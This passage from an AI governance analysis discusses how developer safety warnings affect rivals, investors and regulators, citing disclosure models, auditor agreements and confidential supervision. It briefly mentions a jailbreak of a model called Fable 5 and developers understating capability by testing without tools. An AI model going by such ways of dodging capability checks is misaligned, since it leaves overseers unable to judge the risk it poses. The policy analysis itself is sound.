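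Anthropic's warnings probably affected how officials reacted in June. Mishcon de Reya reports that finance ministers and central bankers were alarmed before the public release, and Canada's finance minister called Mythos "the unknown unknown". Officials who already feared the model had more reason to treat a narrow jailbreak as an emergency. But the immediate cause of their reaction was a finding by Amazon's researchers, who could have made it even if Anthropic had never warned anyone. If governments restrict developers for giving true warnings, other developers will learn not to give them.

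### How rivals read a warning

Competitors also read safety warnings, and a developer that believes a rival has pulled ahead may speed up. Ding modelled this for warnings that come with proof of the danger. In the model, a laboratory finds a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish the evidence. Publishing lets others fix the weakness but also suggests that the laboratory's research is advanced. A laboratory with a larger lead has more to lose if its rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

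The following numbers fit Ding's equations. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are far ahead, and the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks a laboratory has at least a 50% chance of being far ahead. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 units of profit and a less advanced one loses 2. Preparing a warning costs between 0 and 12 units, with every cost equally likely.

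| Reward for warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Rival speeds up after a warning | Rival speeds up, as a share of all dangerous findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 25% | 37.5% | 75% | 22.5% |

A 50% higher reward more than doubles how often the rival speeds up. A regulator who checked only whether the warnings were true and who sent them would see no change, because exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories in both rows.

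The source of the reward also matters. If a laboratory gains from warning only because a repair makes an accident less likely, then every voluntary warning reduces the overall risk, because the laboratory would suffer from an accident too and would not otherwise accept the cost of warning. Ding shows that outside rewards can remove this guarantee. A rise in share price would be an outside reward, so if investors reward warnings, some warnings could make everyone less safe.

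Rivals may also doubt the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger, that decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence. Both set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so they don't act together even after a compelling warning. If a laboratory shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival trusts shared evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it.

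These models suggest that if developers exaggerated dangers, one that later found a severe danger would have trouble persuading others to slow down. If investors rewarded alarming claims, competitors would have reason to dismiss every warning as marketing, as Altman did in April. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a limited disaster would not change the race much unless governments also changed what developers stood to gain or lose.

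Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that when luck plays a large part in who wins a technology race, the race is safer if competitors know each other's abilities than if they have to guess. Openness about abilities becomes the most dangerous option only if a small lead almost guarantees victory.

### Rules that weaken both incentives

A government could publish the test results that trigger a restriction and apply the same triggers to every developer. Investors would then learn how capable a model is from the results and little more from the restriction, so developers would have less reason to seek one. Frank and secretive developers with the same results would also be treated the same, so developers would lose less by being frank.

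Common rules also have the advantage of slowing every laboratory at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe. In one illustration, three competing laboratories pass through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, and a common limit on research lengthens that period to 69 months. If only one laboratory in the model holds back, the others do not slow down, because each still gains as much from moving fast.

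Developers can aim to stay just below published thresholds, for instance by testing a model without the tools that would reveal its full ability.

Developers could choose whether to take part in the voluntary review of June 2026 and might never learn its thresholds, which makes it almost the opposite of a published rule. Officials reportedly felt that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order, although the review was optional. Investors can read the most into an official label when the threshold is secret, and developers have the most to fear from one when the process is optional but has hidden expectations.

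Outside evaluators would reduce exaggeration and concealment because developers could no longer choose which results to show. They work best if the regulator commits in advance to how much it will test. *Testing, disclosure and approval* (2020) found that applicants may disclose less when a certifier cannot commit to how much information it will gather.

In December 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). This goes further than the June review, which relied on developers to submit each model voluntarily. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, which creates the conflict of interest that Dave and colleagues describe. The minimum standards for internal controls are also not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies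 have to choose auditors before anyone knows what the auditors will measure.

Confidential supervision would let an AI regulator order a repair without alarming customers or advertising the model. US bank examiners rate each bank's condition but keep the ratings secret, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. An AI regulator that worked this way could also have dealt with a weakness like the one in Fable 5 without a public shutdown. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes each public warning much less likely to cause a rival to speed up.

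*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a version of bank supervision for AI. The largest developers would face the strictest standards, and a regulator would look for patterns across companies, such as the same jailbreak working on two companies' models. Such comparisons would have helped settle in June whether Fable 5's weakness was unusual.

One drawback of secrecy, which follows from Farrell and Gibbons' model, is that a developer speaking only to its regulator has no investors to impress, so it always wants to seem harmless. Confidential supervision therefore needs examiners who test the AI models themselves rather than rely on what developers tell them. Listed companies must also disclose serious risks to shareholders, which limits how much they can keep secret.

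A fine for concealing a danger has to be large enough to offset the chance of not being caught. If hiding the danger is worth $50 million to a developer and a regulator detects one case in ten, the fine must exceed $500 million. If the regulator detects one case in four, it must exceed $200 million. But a developer can avoid either fine by not testing, as Dahm and colleagues warn, so the law also has to require the tests. Protecting developers that report a danger promptly, as the workshop participants proposed, would also reduce what they lose by reporting it.

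Even with the right penalties, competition can push developers to release too early. Choi and colleagues found that liability can align the developers' joint interest with society's while each still hurries to launch before the other, and they suggest that this may justify direct rules on release. The June review and the December agreement are voluntary, so neither legally requires a developer to find out how dangerous its model is.
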